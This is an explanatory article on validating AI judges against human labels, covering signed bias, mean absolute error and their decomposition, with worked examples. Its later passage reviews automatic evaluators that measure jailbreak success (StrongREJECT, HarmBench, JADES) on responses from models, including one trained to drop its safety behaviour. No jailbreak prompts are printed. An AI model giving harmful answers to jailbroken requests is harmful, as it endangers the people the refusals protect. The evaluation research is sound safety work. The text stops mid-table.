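# Signed bias and unsigned error when an AI judge is checked against human labels

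## What is compared when an AI judge is validated

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model, that scores the outputs of another model, called the target model. It receives an output, the request that produced it and rating instructions, and it returns a score, such as a number from 1 to 10 or a yes or no. Judges now do a lot of work that paid raters used to do. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, mention content moderation, benchmark scoring and automated red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave.

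Evaluators validate an AI judge by having people score a sample of the outputs it scored, then comparing the two sets of scores item by item. The average signed difference shows whether the judge rates too high or too low overall. The average absolute difference, which ignores the sign, shows how far the judge's score typically is from the human score on a single item. These two averages can rank the same judges in opposite orders.

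### Why a model does the scoring

People use AI judges mostly to save money and time. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a model produces ratings quickly and cheaply. The savings are largest where grading takes expertise. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce published AI research, puts human grading at 12 hours per paper. At its hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that costs $1,200 per paper, hundreds of dollars more than the most expensive model judge in the comparison.

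Simple ratings cost far less, but human raters still cost many times more than an AI judge. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, needed to check whether a persuasive image supported a model's account of it. They put the cost of three human raters at about $0.60 per item, and that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $0.017, with each item taking the model two seconds. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a fee of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra and about four cents for JEV, a judge with middling accuracy. Organisations also want repeatability, which Guerdan and colleagues list alongside efficiency and scale.

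### The validation set

A validation set is a table with one row per item, meaning one output from one target model. Each row names the target model and gives the judge's score and the human score it is compared against, called the human reference. The human reference may come from one rater or several. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had one annotator check each answer in *LongDS-Bench*, a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) collected 10 ratings per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity, then combined them into one score per sentence.

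Here is an invented validation set with six items, two target models and a scale from 1 to 10. The target model has its own column because a judge may over-rate one model and under-rate another.

| Item | Target model | Human reference | Judge score | d | Size of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 6 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 9 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
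| 5 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 10 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean | | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Everything starts from the difference d, which belongs to a single item:

d = judge score − human reference

A positive d means that the judge gave the output more than people did. The signed bias is the mean of d over all n items:

signed bias = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n = (2 + 3 + 1 − 1 + 0 − 2) / 6 = +0.5

Subtracting the column averages gives the same answer, 6.0 − 5.5 = 0.5. The signed bias matters to anyone who publishes a judge's average score because it equals the difference between that average and the one people would have produced on the same items.

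The mean absolute error, or MAE, drops the signs before averaging:

MAE = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n = (2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.5

So this judge scores half a point too high on average, and its score for a single output is typically a point and a half away from the human score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define both quantities the same way, and they add the MAE because positive and negative differences can cancel in a signed average.

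The spread is the standard deviation of d. It measures how much the differences vary around their own mean:

spread = √[ ((d₁ − signed bias)² + … + (dₙ − signed bias)²) / n ] = √(17.5 / 6) ≈ 1.7

Subtract half a point from every judge score in the table and the signed bias falls to zero, but the spread stays at 1.7. It is the part of the disagreement that no constant adjustment can remove. (Many statistics packages divide by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 1.9 here. With several hundred items the choice hardly matters.)

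All three numbers are in points on the rating scale, and half a point is a larger difference on a 1 to 7 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried four scales and converted every score to the 1 to 7 range before making any comparisons.

Many validations report a correlation instead. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight-line relation to the human scores, on a range from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation does the same for the two rank orders. For the six items, the correlations are 0.82 and 0.77. A constant offset changes neither one. For example, adding one point to every judge score in the table triples the signed bias to +1.5 and raises the MAE to 1.8, but both correlations stay the same.

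Signed bias compares the judge with human raters, who may themselves be wrong. A bias of +0.5 means the judge rates half a point higher than these particular raters working from these particular instructions. Guerdan and colleagues go further, arguing that a single correct rating rarely exists for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. "The judge over-rates" therefore means that the judge rates higher than the human reference.

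### Judges that answer yes or no

The same definitions work for a judge that only passes or fails an output. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, d is +1 when the judge passes something people failed, −1 when it fails something people passed, and 0 when they agree. The mean of d is the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate, which is the error in the pass rate an evaluator would report. The MAE is the share of items the judge got wrong, taking the human verdict as right.

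Xu and colleagues published counts that show this on real data. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge whether an AI agent's answers to data-analysis questions matched reference answers. Three annotators checked 450 answers against the references without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | People: fail | People: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: fail | 212 | 9 |
| Judge: pass | 22 | 207 |

Of the 450 answers, the judge wrongly passed 22 and wrongly failed 9. It passed 50.9% of the answers and people passed 48.0%, so its signed bias is (22 − 9) / 450, or +2.9 percentage points. Its MAE is (22 + 9) / 450, which means 6.9% of its verdicts were wrong. The pass rates apply only to the audit sample, because Xu and colleagues chose it so that the judge had passed roughly half of the answers.

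Lee and colleagues found a bias in the other direction. On 300 pairs of images and explanations, their GPT-6 Astra judge rejected 33 explanations that most raters had accepted and accepted 9 that most had rejected. The signed bias was −8 points, and 14% of verdicts were wrong.

For a yes/no judge, the spread adds no information beyond the signed bias and the MAE. Every d is −1, 0 or +1, so squaring it gives the same result as dropping its sign, and the spread is √(MAE − signed bias²).

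The usual statistic for verdicts of this kind is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, given how often each side gives a yes verdict; 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the judge and people agreed on 93.1% of answers. Chance would have produced about 50%, so kappa is (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.86. That is high, but kappa doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict. Swapping the 22 and the 9 in the table would turn a lenient judge into a strict one without changing kappa.

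### Another meaning of "bias"

Much of the research on AI judges uses "bias" to name a cause of the judge's verdicts, not a signed difference from human labels. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, favours longer answers, and self-preference bias favours the judge's own outputs. Researchers usually look for these biases by changing the input and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, if swapping two answers changes the winner, position affected the verdict. This kind of test needs no human scores. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) observes that almost all of this literature characterises bias through such changes in output.

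Signed bias is measured without reference to its cause, so it can differ from bias in the sense of a specific tendency, such as favoring long answers. Suppose a judge over-rates long answers by one point and under-rates short ones by one point. It has a length bias, but its signed bias is zero on a sample with equal numbers of each. A judge can also have a signed bias for reasons other than the familiar tendencies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges over-rated toxicity most on a scale from −3 to 3, and they suspect this is because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the range.

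Human scores help explain why a judge's ratings differ from people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how judges and people rate the verbosity of the same responses. The judges' ratings correlated with raw response length at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. So judges rely on length far more than people do when they rate verbosity. These correlations don't show whether judges rate verbosity too high on average.

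*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses "bias" in its statistical sense, to mean the signed gap between the rate a yes/no judge reports and the true rate. It treats human labels as the standard of truth.

### How often anyone checks

AI judges are validated less often than their popularity would suggest. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 3,334 papers it kept on text generation, 254 (7.6%) compared a judge's results with human ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (October 2026) cite this analysis as finding that fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment, but the percentage is of all the text-generation papers, whether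 or not they used a judge.

Those 254 papers are 7.6% of all 3,334, but most of the 3,334 never used a judge. Among the 679 that did, the share is 37%. The 8% figure is accurate for the whole field, but applying it to studies with a judge understates the share almost fivefold and so exaggerates the neglect.

Even after the correction, nearly two thirds of the papers with a judge report no comparison with people, although some may rely on a validation published elsewhere. The use of judges grew from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but only 16% of papers in 2025 validated one. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. The counts are approximate because a language model decided which papers contained a validation. Its answers matched those of human annotators 88.9% of the time on a sample of 90 papers.

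Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that adoption of AI judges was outpacing scrutiny. Kim objects that researchers typically report an agreement figure and treat it as enough to justify replacing human ratings. Yang and colleagues found that papers comparing judges with people mostly report Spearman or Pearson correlations. A judge could score every output two points higher than people do and still correlate perfectly with them.

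## Computing both numbers and reading the gap between them

The signed bias and the MAE come from the same list of differences, so each limits the values the other can take. Counting over-ratings and under-ratings separately makes these limits easiest to see.

The mean over-rating, O, is the sum of the positive differences divided by the total number of items. The mean under-rating, U, is the sum of the absolute values of the negative differences divided by the same total. In the six-item validation set, the judge over-rated three outputs by 2, 3 and 1 points, so O = 6/6 = 1.0. It under-rated two outputs by 1 and 2 points, so U = 3/6 = 0.5. Item 5, where the judge matched the human label, adds nothing to either sum but still counts in the divisor.

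Under-ratings pull the signed average down. Once the signs are gone, they push the average up, just as over-ratings do:

signed bias = O − U = 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5

MAE = O + U = 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5

These two identities hold for any set of differences, whatever the rating scale, the sample size or the pattern of errors. Since neither O nor U can be negative, O − U can never be larger in size than O + U, and so the size of the signed bias never exceeds the MAE. The gap between them is (O + U) − (O − U) = 2U when over-ratings dominate, and 2O when under-ratings do. In one line:

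MAE = size of the signed bias + 2 × the smaller of O and U

For the six items, the MAE (1.5) equals the signed bias (0.5) plus twice the under-rating averaged over all six items (0.5). The under-rating is doubled because each point of it cancels a point of over-rating in the signed bias, while the MAE counts both points. The two measures are equal in size only when no two differences have opposite signs. For example, the judge over-rated all three outputs from target model A, and on those three the signed bias and the MAE are both 2.0.

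*Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives an example in which the forecast with less bias has the larger MAE. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is 11 every month, so it is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low. Its bias is 0 and its MAE is 1. A second forecast rises and falls with demand but is always 0.5 too low, so its bias is −0.5 and its MAE is 0.5.

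Both forecasts fall short by the same average amount (U = 0.5), but the flat forecast also overshoots by an average of 0.5 (O = 0.5), while the second never overshoots. The flat forecast has zero bias only because its additional errors cancel its shortfalls. An AI judge can have low bias for the same reason. That may be acceptable to someone who publishes only the judge's average, but someone who filters outputs one at a time should prefer a judge like the second forecast.

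### Recovering O and U from a report

Few validations report O and U, but anyone can work them out from a report that gives both averages:

O = (MAE + signed bias) / 2

U = (MAE − signed bias) / 2

In the audit by Lee and colleagues, 14% of the judge's verdicts were wrong and the signed bias was −8 points, so O = (14 − 8)/2 = 3% and U = (14 + 8)/2 = 11%. On 300 items, that makes 9 wrong acceptances and 33 wrong rejections, which are the counts they found. For a yes/no judge, the two averages are therefore enough to calculate how many errors were made in each direction. This is useful when one kind of error is more serious than the other, as when a safety filter passes a harmful output.

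On a longer scale, O and U don't separate how often the judge erred from how large its errors were. An O of 1.0 could mean that the judge gave every output one point too many, or that it gave a tenth of them ten points too many. If a report rounds both averages to one decimal place, O and U can also each be off by as much as 0.05.

The signed bias and the MAE must cover the same items on the same scale. When they do, the size of the bias can't exceed the MAE, so a report with a bias of −0.6 and an MAE of 0.5 contains a mistake or uses different data for the two averages. The formulas also work on figures averaged over several data sets, as long as both averages weight the data sets the same way and the biases keep their signs. If the report averaged the absolute biases instead, (MAE + mean absolute bias)/2 is the average of the larger of O and U in each data set, and it doesn't show which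 was larger.

### The same split in map comparison

Geographers arrived at this split while comparing maps. Two cell-by-cell maps of vegetation density in the same region can differ because one shows more vegetation overall, or because they show the same amount in different places. Pontius, Thontteh and Chen (2008), in *Components of information for multiple resolution comparison between maps*, separated these two kinds of disagreement and applied the method to vegetation maps of Africa. They ran the analysis once with squared differences and once with absolute differences.

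In the absolute version, quantity disagreement is the size of the mean difference, which for a judge is the size of the signed bias. Allocation disagreement is the rest of the MAE, or twice the smaller of O and U. In the yes/no audit by Xu and colleagues, the judge wrongly passed 22 of 450 answers and wrongly failed 9. Quantity disagreement is therefore 13/450, or 2.9%, and allocation disagreement is 18/450, or 4.0%. Together they make up the 6.9% of verdicts that were wrong. More than half of the errors cancelled out in the judge's overall pass rate.

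Pontius (2022), in *Metrics That Make a Difference*, calls the two components fundamental and says they appear too rarely in research and software. He intends the method for any paired measurements of the same thing, including two diagnoses of a patient whose true condition is unknown. An AI judge and a human rater are in much the same position. According to the book's foreword, Pontius declared "Death to Kappa" in 2011. The foreword describes kappa as a rather blunt tool for measuring change between maps. Kappa also doesn't show whether an AI judge is lenient or strict.

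The software that implements the method divides the error further, into three components that R Documentation's *Mean Absolute Deviation (MAD)* lists as quantity, allocation between regions of the map, and allocation between cells within a region. With target models in place of regions, the six-item table splits as follows.

- The overall signed bias is +0.5, so the quantity component is 0.5.
- The differences sum to +6 for target model A and −3 for target model B. Dropping the sign of each sum gives (6 + 3)/6 = 1.5. Subtracting the quantity component leaves 1.0 for cancellation between the target models.
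- The MAE is also 1.5, so nothing remains for cancellation within a target model.

All of the cancellation happens between the two models. People gave model A an average of 5.3 and model B an average of 5.7. The judge gave them 7.3 and 4.7, so it reversed their order by a wide margin. The overall bias of half a point doesn't show this reversal. The gap of 1.0 between the bias and the MAE shows that some errors cancelled, but you need the column of target models to see which ones.

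### Squared error splits cleanly and absolute error does not

The mean squared error, the average of d², splits exactly into a part for the bias and a part for the spread. For the six items it is (4 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/6, or 3.17.

To derive the split, write each difference as the signed bias plus a remainder e, so that d = bias + e. Squaring gives

d² = bias² + 2 × bias × e + e²

Now average over all items. The remainders average to zero by construction, so the middle term disappears. The average of e² is the square of the spread. That leaves

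mean squared error = bias² + spread²

which for the six items is 3.17 = 0.25 + 2.92. The bias accounts for 8% of the squared error. (The identity is exact only for the spread that divides by n.)

The MAE has no middle term that averages away. An offset makes a difference larger when the remainder has the same sign and smaller when it has the opposite sign, so the offset's effect on the MAE depends on how the remainders are distributed. Subtracting the half-point offset from every judge score in the six-item table moves three scores closer to the human ones and three further away, so the MAE stays at exactly 1.5.

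The bias and the spread together don't determine the MAE. One judge might score half of the items one point too high and the other half one point too low. Another might match the human labels on three quarters of the items, score an eighth two points too high, and score the remaining eighth two points too low. Both have a bias of 0 and a spread of 1, but the MAE is 1.0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

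Robeson and Willmott (2023), in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, get around this with a weighting scheme that divides each absolute error into three parts: bias; "proportionality", a tendency to be too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other; and the scatter that remains around a straight-line fit. The three parts add up to the MAE, but the division is a convention, and it shrinks the bias. In their six-point example, the predictions are too low by 1.0 on average and the MAE is 2.0, but applying their weights gives a bias part of only 0.67. Robeson and Willmott acknowledge the shrinkage and advise reporting the ordinary signed bias as well.

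Their category of proportionality is still worth borrowing. A judge that avoids both ends of the scale over-rates poor outputs and under-rates good ones, which can leave its signed bias near zero. Robeson and Willmott show this pattern in a reconstruction of the Colorado River's annual flow from tree rings. The reconstruction's MAE was 2.12 billion cubic metres. Bias made up only 0.08 billion of that, but proportionality error made up 34%, mostly because the reconstruction set high-flow years too low. A correction cut that share to 19% but lowered the MAE only slightly, to 2.05 billion.

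A small spread can also mislead, because it may come from a judge whose scores vary too little. Fanglin Yang (2015), a researcher at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, split the error of weather forecasts into a part for the mean and a part for the pattern around it. He found that when forecasts correlate poorly with what happened, the pattern part is smaller for smooth forecasts that vary too little. The same algebra applies to judges. If a judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.5, the spread of its errors is smallest when its scores vary half as much as people's do.

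Squaring also gives a lot of weight to a few large errors. In the zigzag example from *Error measures*, the second forecast has the lower mean squared error, 0.25 against 1. If a single month's demand changes from 10 to 20, its mean squared error becomes the higher of the two, 11.25 against 9, but its MAE is still lower, 1.5 against 1.8. Robeson and Willmott prefer the MAE as a measure of typical error for this reason, which is a good one when people use the judge's scores one at a time. The squared error is more useful for working out how much of the disagreement is bias. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* splits the error further for three models of streamflow at 1,021 US sites, with components for concepts such as season and variability.

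### How little a bias moves the MAE

For one common pattern of errors, the bias and the spread do determine the MAE. If the differences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), dropping the signs folds the negative side of the curve onto the positive side. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give the mean of the folded curve, which is the MAE:

MAE = spread × √(2/π) × exp(−bias² / (2 × spread²)) + bias × [1 − 2Φ(−bias/spread)]

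Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a spread of 1 and a bias of 0.2, the formula gives 0.798 × 0.980 + 0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.421), or 0.81. Other biases with the same spread give the following values.

| Signed bias | MAE | Increase over zero bias | Gap between MAE and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 2% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.40 |
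| 1.0 | 1.17 | 46% | 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.02 | 153% | 0.02 |

A bias of 0.2 adds less than 0.02 to the MAE. When the bias is zero, half of the differences are positive and half are negative. Raising every judge score slightly makes the positive differences larger and the negative ones smaller by the same amount, so the two effects almost cancel. As long as the bias is small compared with the spread, the MAE is roughly 0.8 × spread + 0.4 × bias²/spread. Because the bias is squared, a small bias adds very little. Once the bias is several times the spread, nearly every difference has the same sign and the MAE is about the size of the bias.

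This matters most when an evaluator compares target models that are close in quality. Suppose people give one model an average of 7.1 and another 7.0. The judge has no bias on the better model and over-rates the weaker one by 0.2, and its errors have a spread of 1 on both. It scores them 7.1 and 7.2, which reverses their order. Its MAE is 0.80 on the first model and 0.81 on the second, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

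As the sample grows, the bias becomes detectable long before the change in the MAE does. With 400 items and a spread of 1, the standard error of the signed bias (the typical amount by which it varies from sample to sample) is 1/√400, or 0.05. A bias of 0.2 is four standard errors from zero, so it is easy to detect. Tsagris and colleagues also give the variance of the folded curve, which implies a standard error of about 0.03 for the MAE. The increase in the MAE is about half of that, too small to distinguish from sampling variation.

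The tracking signal, which forecasters use to test for bias, combines both averages, but it doesn't carry over to a validation set. *Error measures* describes it as the running sum of the errors divided by the MAE, and gives the rule of thumb that values consistently beyond ±4 are evidence of bias. But chance alone tends to move the sum further from zero as items are added. For 400 items from an unbiased judge with normally distributed differences, the sum's standard deviation is about 25 times the MAE, so a limit of ±4 would flag almost any judge as biased.

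Real ratings are never exactly normal, because they sit on a bounded scale and are often whole numbers. For the six-item table, the formula gives 1.42, while the actual MAE is 1.5. The formula is useless for yes/no verdicts. For the audit by Xu and colleagues, it would give an MAE of about 21%, three times the true figure, because most differences there are zero. The table shows roughly how the MAE responds to a bias, but the MAE itself should always be computed from the data.

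### Tuning a judge for one number can worsen the other

Evaluators often try several prompts or rating scales and keep the one whose scores best match the human labels. If they choose by MAE alone, they may pick one that consistently scores too high or too low.

The constant score that minimises the MAE is the median of the human scores, the value with half of the scores on either side. As with small offsets, raising the constant slightly increases the error on every item at or below it and reduces the error on every item above it, so the MAE keeps falling as long as more than half of the human scores are above the constant. The signed bias is zero only when the constant equals the mean. If the scores are symmetrical, the median and mean coincide and the same constant achieves both results, but if the scores are skewed, the two differ.

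Suppose people give a 1 to 90% of outputs and an 8 to the rest, as they might when rating the toxicity of mostly harmless text. The median score is 1 and the mean is 1.7. Suppose also that two judges ignore the outputs, and each gives its own fixed score every time.

| Judge | Signed bias | MAE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 4.90 |
| Always answers 1.7 | 0 | 1.26 | 4.41 |

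The first judge is exactly right on 90% of items and seven points too low on the others, so its MAE and the size of its bias are both 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Adding 0.7 to each of its scores gives the second judge, which is 0.7 too high on 90% of items and 6.3 too low on the rest. This removes the bias but raises the MAE to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 6.3 = 1.26. The mean squared error falls, because the constant shift that removes the bias is also the one that minimizes squared error.

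Neither judge is useful, because neither can distinguish a toxic output from a harmless one. Both have a spread of 2.1, which equals the standard deviation of the human scores and is the spread a judge with no information would have.

Forecasters know this problem from products that sell only occasionally. *Error measures* gives the example of three products that sell an average of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. All three have median sales of zero, so forecasting zero for every period gives the lowest expected MAE, but a shop that relied on that forecast would stock nothing. Steve Morlidge, in an article quoted in *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, writes that the size of the non-zero values makes no difference once at least half the periods are zero. Likewise, in the toxicity example, 1 would still be the best constant answer by MAE if people gave the worst tenth of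 outputs an 80 instead of an 8.

The same problem can arise with a yes/no judge. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is wrong on 10% of all outputs, with a bias of −10 points. Another judge finds 50 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. It is also wrong on 10%, so the two judges have the same MAE, but the second has zero bias.

Choosing a judge by signed bias alone is no safer, because one that always answered 1.7 would get a perfect score. An evaluator who tunes a judge on skewed labels should check both signed bias and MAE, and compare them with those of the best constant answer. A judge that can't beat a constant answer on MAE may still provide information about the labels, as the second yes/no judge does, but its MAE doesn't show this.

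### The four combinations of bias and MAE

Bias and MAE need separate thresholds for what counts as low, and both depend on the use. A bias of 0.4 is large if the target models differ by 0.2, while an MAE of 0.4 on a 10-point scale is small for almost any purpose. With a single threshold, "high bias and low MAE" could not occur, because the size of the bias never exceeds the MAE. The figures in the table are invented, for a scale from 1 to 10.

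| | Low MAE | High MAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Low bias** | Bias 0, MAE 0.3. The judge is close to people on single outputs and on average. | Bias 0, MAE 1.5. Large errors cancel. The average may be usable, but single scores are unreliable. |
| **High bias** | Bias +0.4, MAE 0.4. Single scores are nearly right, but all the errors lean one way, enough to distort a close comparison. | Bias +1.4, MAE 1.5. The judge is far from people, and almost all of its error is over-rating. |

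The combination of low bias and high MAE is the easiest to misread. The judge's average score is right for the mix of outputs in the validation set because its positive and negative errors cancel out, but they may not cancel out in a different mix. The comparison between target models can also be wrong, as in the six-item table.

When bias and MAE are both high, the gap between them helps show whether the judge errs mostly in one direction or substantially in both. With a bias of +1.4 and an MAE of 1.5, O is 1.45 and U is only 0.05, so nearly all the error is over-rating. With the same bias and an MAE of 3.0, O is 2.2 and U is 0.8, so the judge also under-rates a good deal.

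A small gap shows only that the errors share a direction. They may still differ greatly in size, so an evaluator can't assume that the judge has a constant offset to subtract. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of outputs and scores the other 20% seven points too high. Its bias and MAE are both 1.4, so there is no gap. Subtracting 1.4 from every score would remove the bias but raise the MAE to 2.24, because the 80% of scores that were right would now be 1.4 too low. An evaluator can distinguish this judge from one that is always 1.4 too high by computing the standard deviation of the errors, which is 2.8 for this judge and zero for the other.

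## Published validations that report both numbers

Few researchers publish both a signed bias and an MAE for the same judge. Four studies, one from 2024 and three from September and October 2026, report both or give enough detail to calculate the missing one. In three of them, the judges or scores rank differently by bias than by error.

A figure called "recomputed" was calculated from the paper's published values, not reported in the paper. Those values were already rounded, so the figure's last digit may be off.

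### Similar errors, opposite biases

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. Researchers usually use an automatic evaluator to measure how often jailbreaks succeed. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested nine of these evaluators against human raters.

Souly and colleagues gathered responses to 60 forbidden requests from four target models. Three of the models rarely produced anything harmful, so the researchers added a fourth, a version of Mixtral that its developer had trained to drop its safety behaviour. Five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and used the median as the human reference. Their $2,500 budget paid for 1,361 responses.

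| Evaluator | Signed bias | MAE | MAE where people scored above 0 | O (recomputed) | U (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Jailbroken binary | +0.354 | 0.407 | 0.254 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| PICT | +0.232 | 0.291 | 0.278 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| PAIR's evaluator | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
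| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

String matching only checks for stock refusal phrases. The moderation API is OpenAI's content filter, which either flags a response or doesn't. HarmBench is a classifier trained for this job, and the fine-tuned StrongREJECT evaluator is a small model trained on the rubric version's scores. The others are prompts for a language model.

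PAIR's evaluator and the moderation API have almost the same MAE, 0.205 and 0.197. Each has a 95% interval of about ±0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But their biases are +0.152 and −0.161, so on the same responses PAIR's evaluator scores 0.31 higher on average than the API, on a scale with a range of one point. A researcher who chose between them by MAE could substantially overstate or understate harm.

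The API also does very badly on the responses people judged harmful (those they scored above zero), with an MAE of 0.761 against 0.224 for PAIR's evaluator. It rarely flags anything, so it misses most harmful responses, though it is right about most harmless ones.

Its overall MAE looks acceptable only because most of the responses were harmless. The published figures are enough to work out how many. When the human score is zero, an evaluator can't under-rate, so its MAE on those responses is just its average score on them. Souly and colleagues give that average for three evaluators: 0.039 for the rubric, 0.035 for the fine-tuned version and 0.019 for the API. If p is the share of responses that people scored above zero, then for the rubric

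0.077 = (1 − p) × 0.039 + p × 0.196

and p is 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.23 for the fine-tuned version and 0.24 for the API. So people found about three quarters of the responses completely harmless.

Because most human scores are zero, the constant answer with the lowest MAE is zero, and its MAE equals the average human score. That average is at most 0.24, because only 24% of responses scored above zero and none scored above 1. It is at least about 0.18, because the API's average is at least 0.76 × 0.019, or 0.014, and the human average is 0.161 higher. An evaluator that called every response harmless would therefore do about as well on MAE as PAIR's evaluator or the API, and better than the four evaluators at the top of the table. Only HarmBench and the two versions of StrongREJECT have a clearly lower MAE.

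### A small bias made of two larger ones

The rubric version of StrongREJECT has a bias of only +0.012. On harmless responses its bias is +0.039, so it must under-rate the others. Writing b for the bias on responses that people scored above zero,

0.012 = 0.76 × 0.039 + 0.24 × b

which makes b about −0.07. The evaluator gives slightly too much to harmless responses and too little to harmful ones, and the two errors nearly cancel in this mix of responses.

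The cancellation is larger for the fine-tuned version. Its overall bias is −0.023, so a reader who saw only the first column of the table would think it close to unbiased. The same calculation puts its bias at about −0.21 on responses that contain some harm. Its MAE on those responses is 0.244, so nearly all of its error there is under-rating. Both versions would look stricter on a test set with more harmful responses.

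PAIR's evaluator, by contrast, gave harmless responses about 0.20 on average (recomputed) and had almost no bias on the rest. This fits Souly and colleagues' explanation that most older evaluators over-rated responses because they gave a model credit for being willing to answer, even when the answer was useless.

They also checked whether each evaluator ranked jailbreaks in the same order as people did, using responses from one target model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fine-tuned version had the highest rank correlation, 0.900, followed by the rubric at 0.846 and HarmBench at 0.819. No other evaluator exceeded 0.25. The fine-tuned version had neither the smallest bias nor the smallest MAE, although the differences among these three evaluators are small.

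### The same evaluators in 2026

StrongREJECT and HarmBench have continued to agree fairly well with human labels. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six evaluators on two sets of human-labeled responses. JADES, a newer evaluator that splits each request into weighted sub-questions, ranked first on both sets. The StrongREJECT rubric came second, with HarmBench close behind. On the first set, JailbreakQR, the three agreed with the human labels on 92.3%, 89.5% and 88.3% of 400 responses.

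Mu ran HarmBench with its original classifier, built from Llama 2. For the other five, Mu used one recent language model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B without safety refusals, and turned any numerical scores into yes/no verdicts. The result for StrongREJECT is therefore evidence for the design of its rubric, but weaker evidence about the exact evaluator from 2024.

Mu reports accuracy and several related measures but no signed bias. For the second set, JailMeter-Eva, it can be recovered from the F1 score, which for a yes/no judge is

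F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

where a hit is a successful jailbreak that the evaluator recognised. People labelled 73 of the 330 responses as successful. StrongREJECT was right on 93.0%, so it made 23 errors, and its F1 of 85.0% then implies 65 hits. That leaves 8 successful jailbreaks it missed and 15 failed ones it counted as successes. Its signed bias is (15 − 8)/330, or about +2 points, and its MAE is 7%.

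The same method gives JADES a bias of +1.2 points on JailMeter-Eva. On JailbreakQR, where the false positive rate helps determine the counts, its bias is −2.3 points. The sign may have changed because JailbreakQR includes refusals and counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes, while JailMeter-Eva leaves refusals out. But JADES made only 16 errors on one set and 31 on the other, so chance could produce biases of this size. JADES's developers also created JailbreakQR, which is a reason to discount JADES's first place a little.

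Another recent validation, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tested an evaluator that combines three automatic evaluators. It agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 labelled examples, wrongly flagging 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missing 23.6% of the successful ones. These percentages imply that about 41% of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so the evaluator made roughly 58 misses and 8 false alarms. Its signed bias was therefore about −8 points, which chance can't explain, and its MAE was 11%.

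This evaluator under-counts harm, unlike most of those in the 2024 study, which over-counted it. Readers who discount every published jailbreak success rate because older evaluators exaggerated them would therefore adjust this one in the wrong direction. The evaluator missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity.

### The least biased scorer with the largest errors

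Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared language-model judges with older text classifiers on sentiment and toxicity. They built 120 judge designs for each task by combining ten models, three prompts and four rating scales. The judges rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. All figures are in points on the 1 to 7 scale.

| Scorer | Task | Size of bias | MAE |
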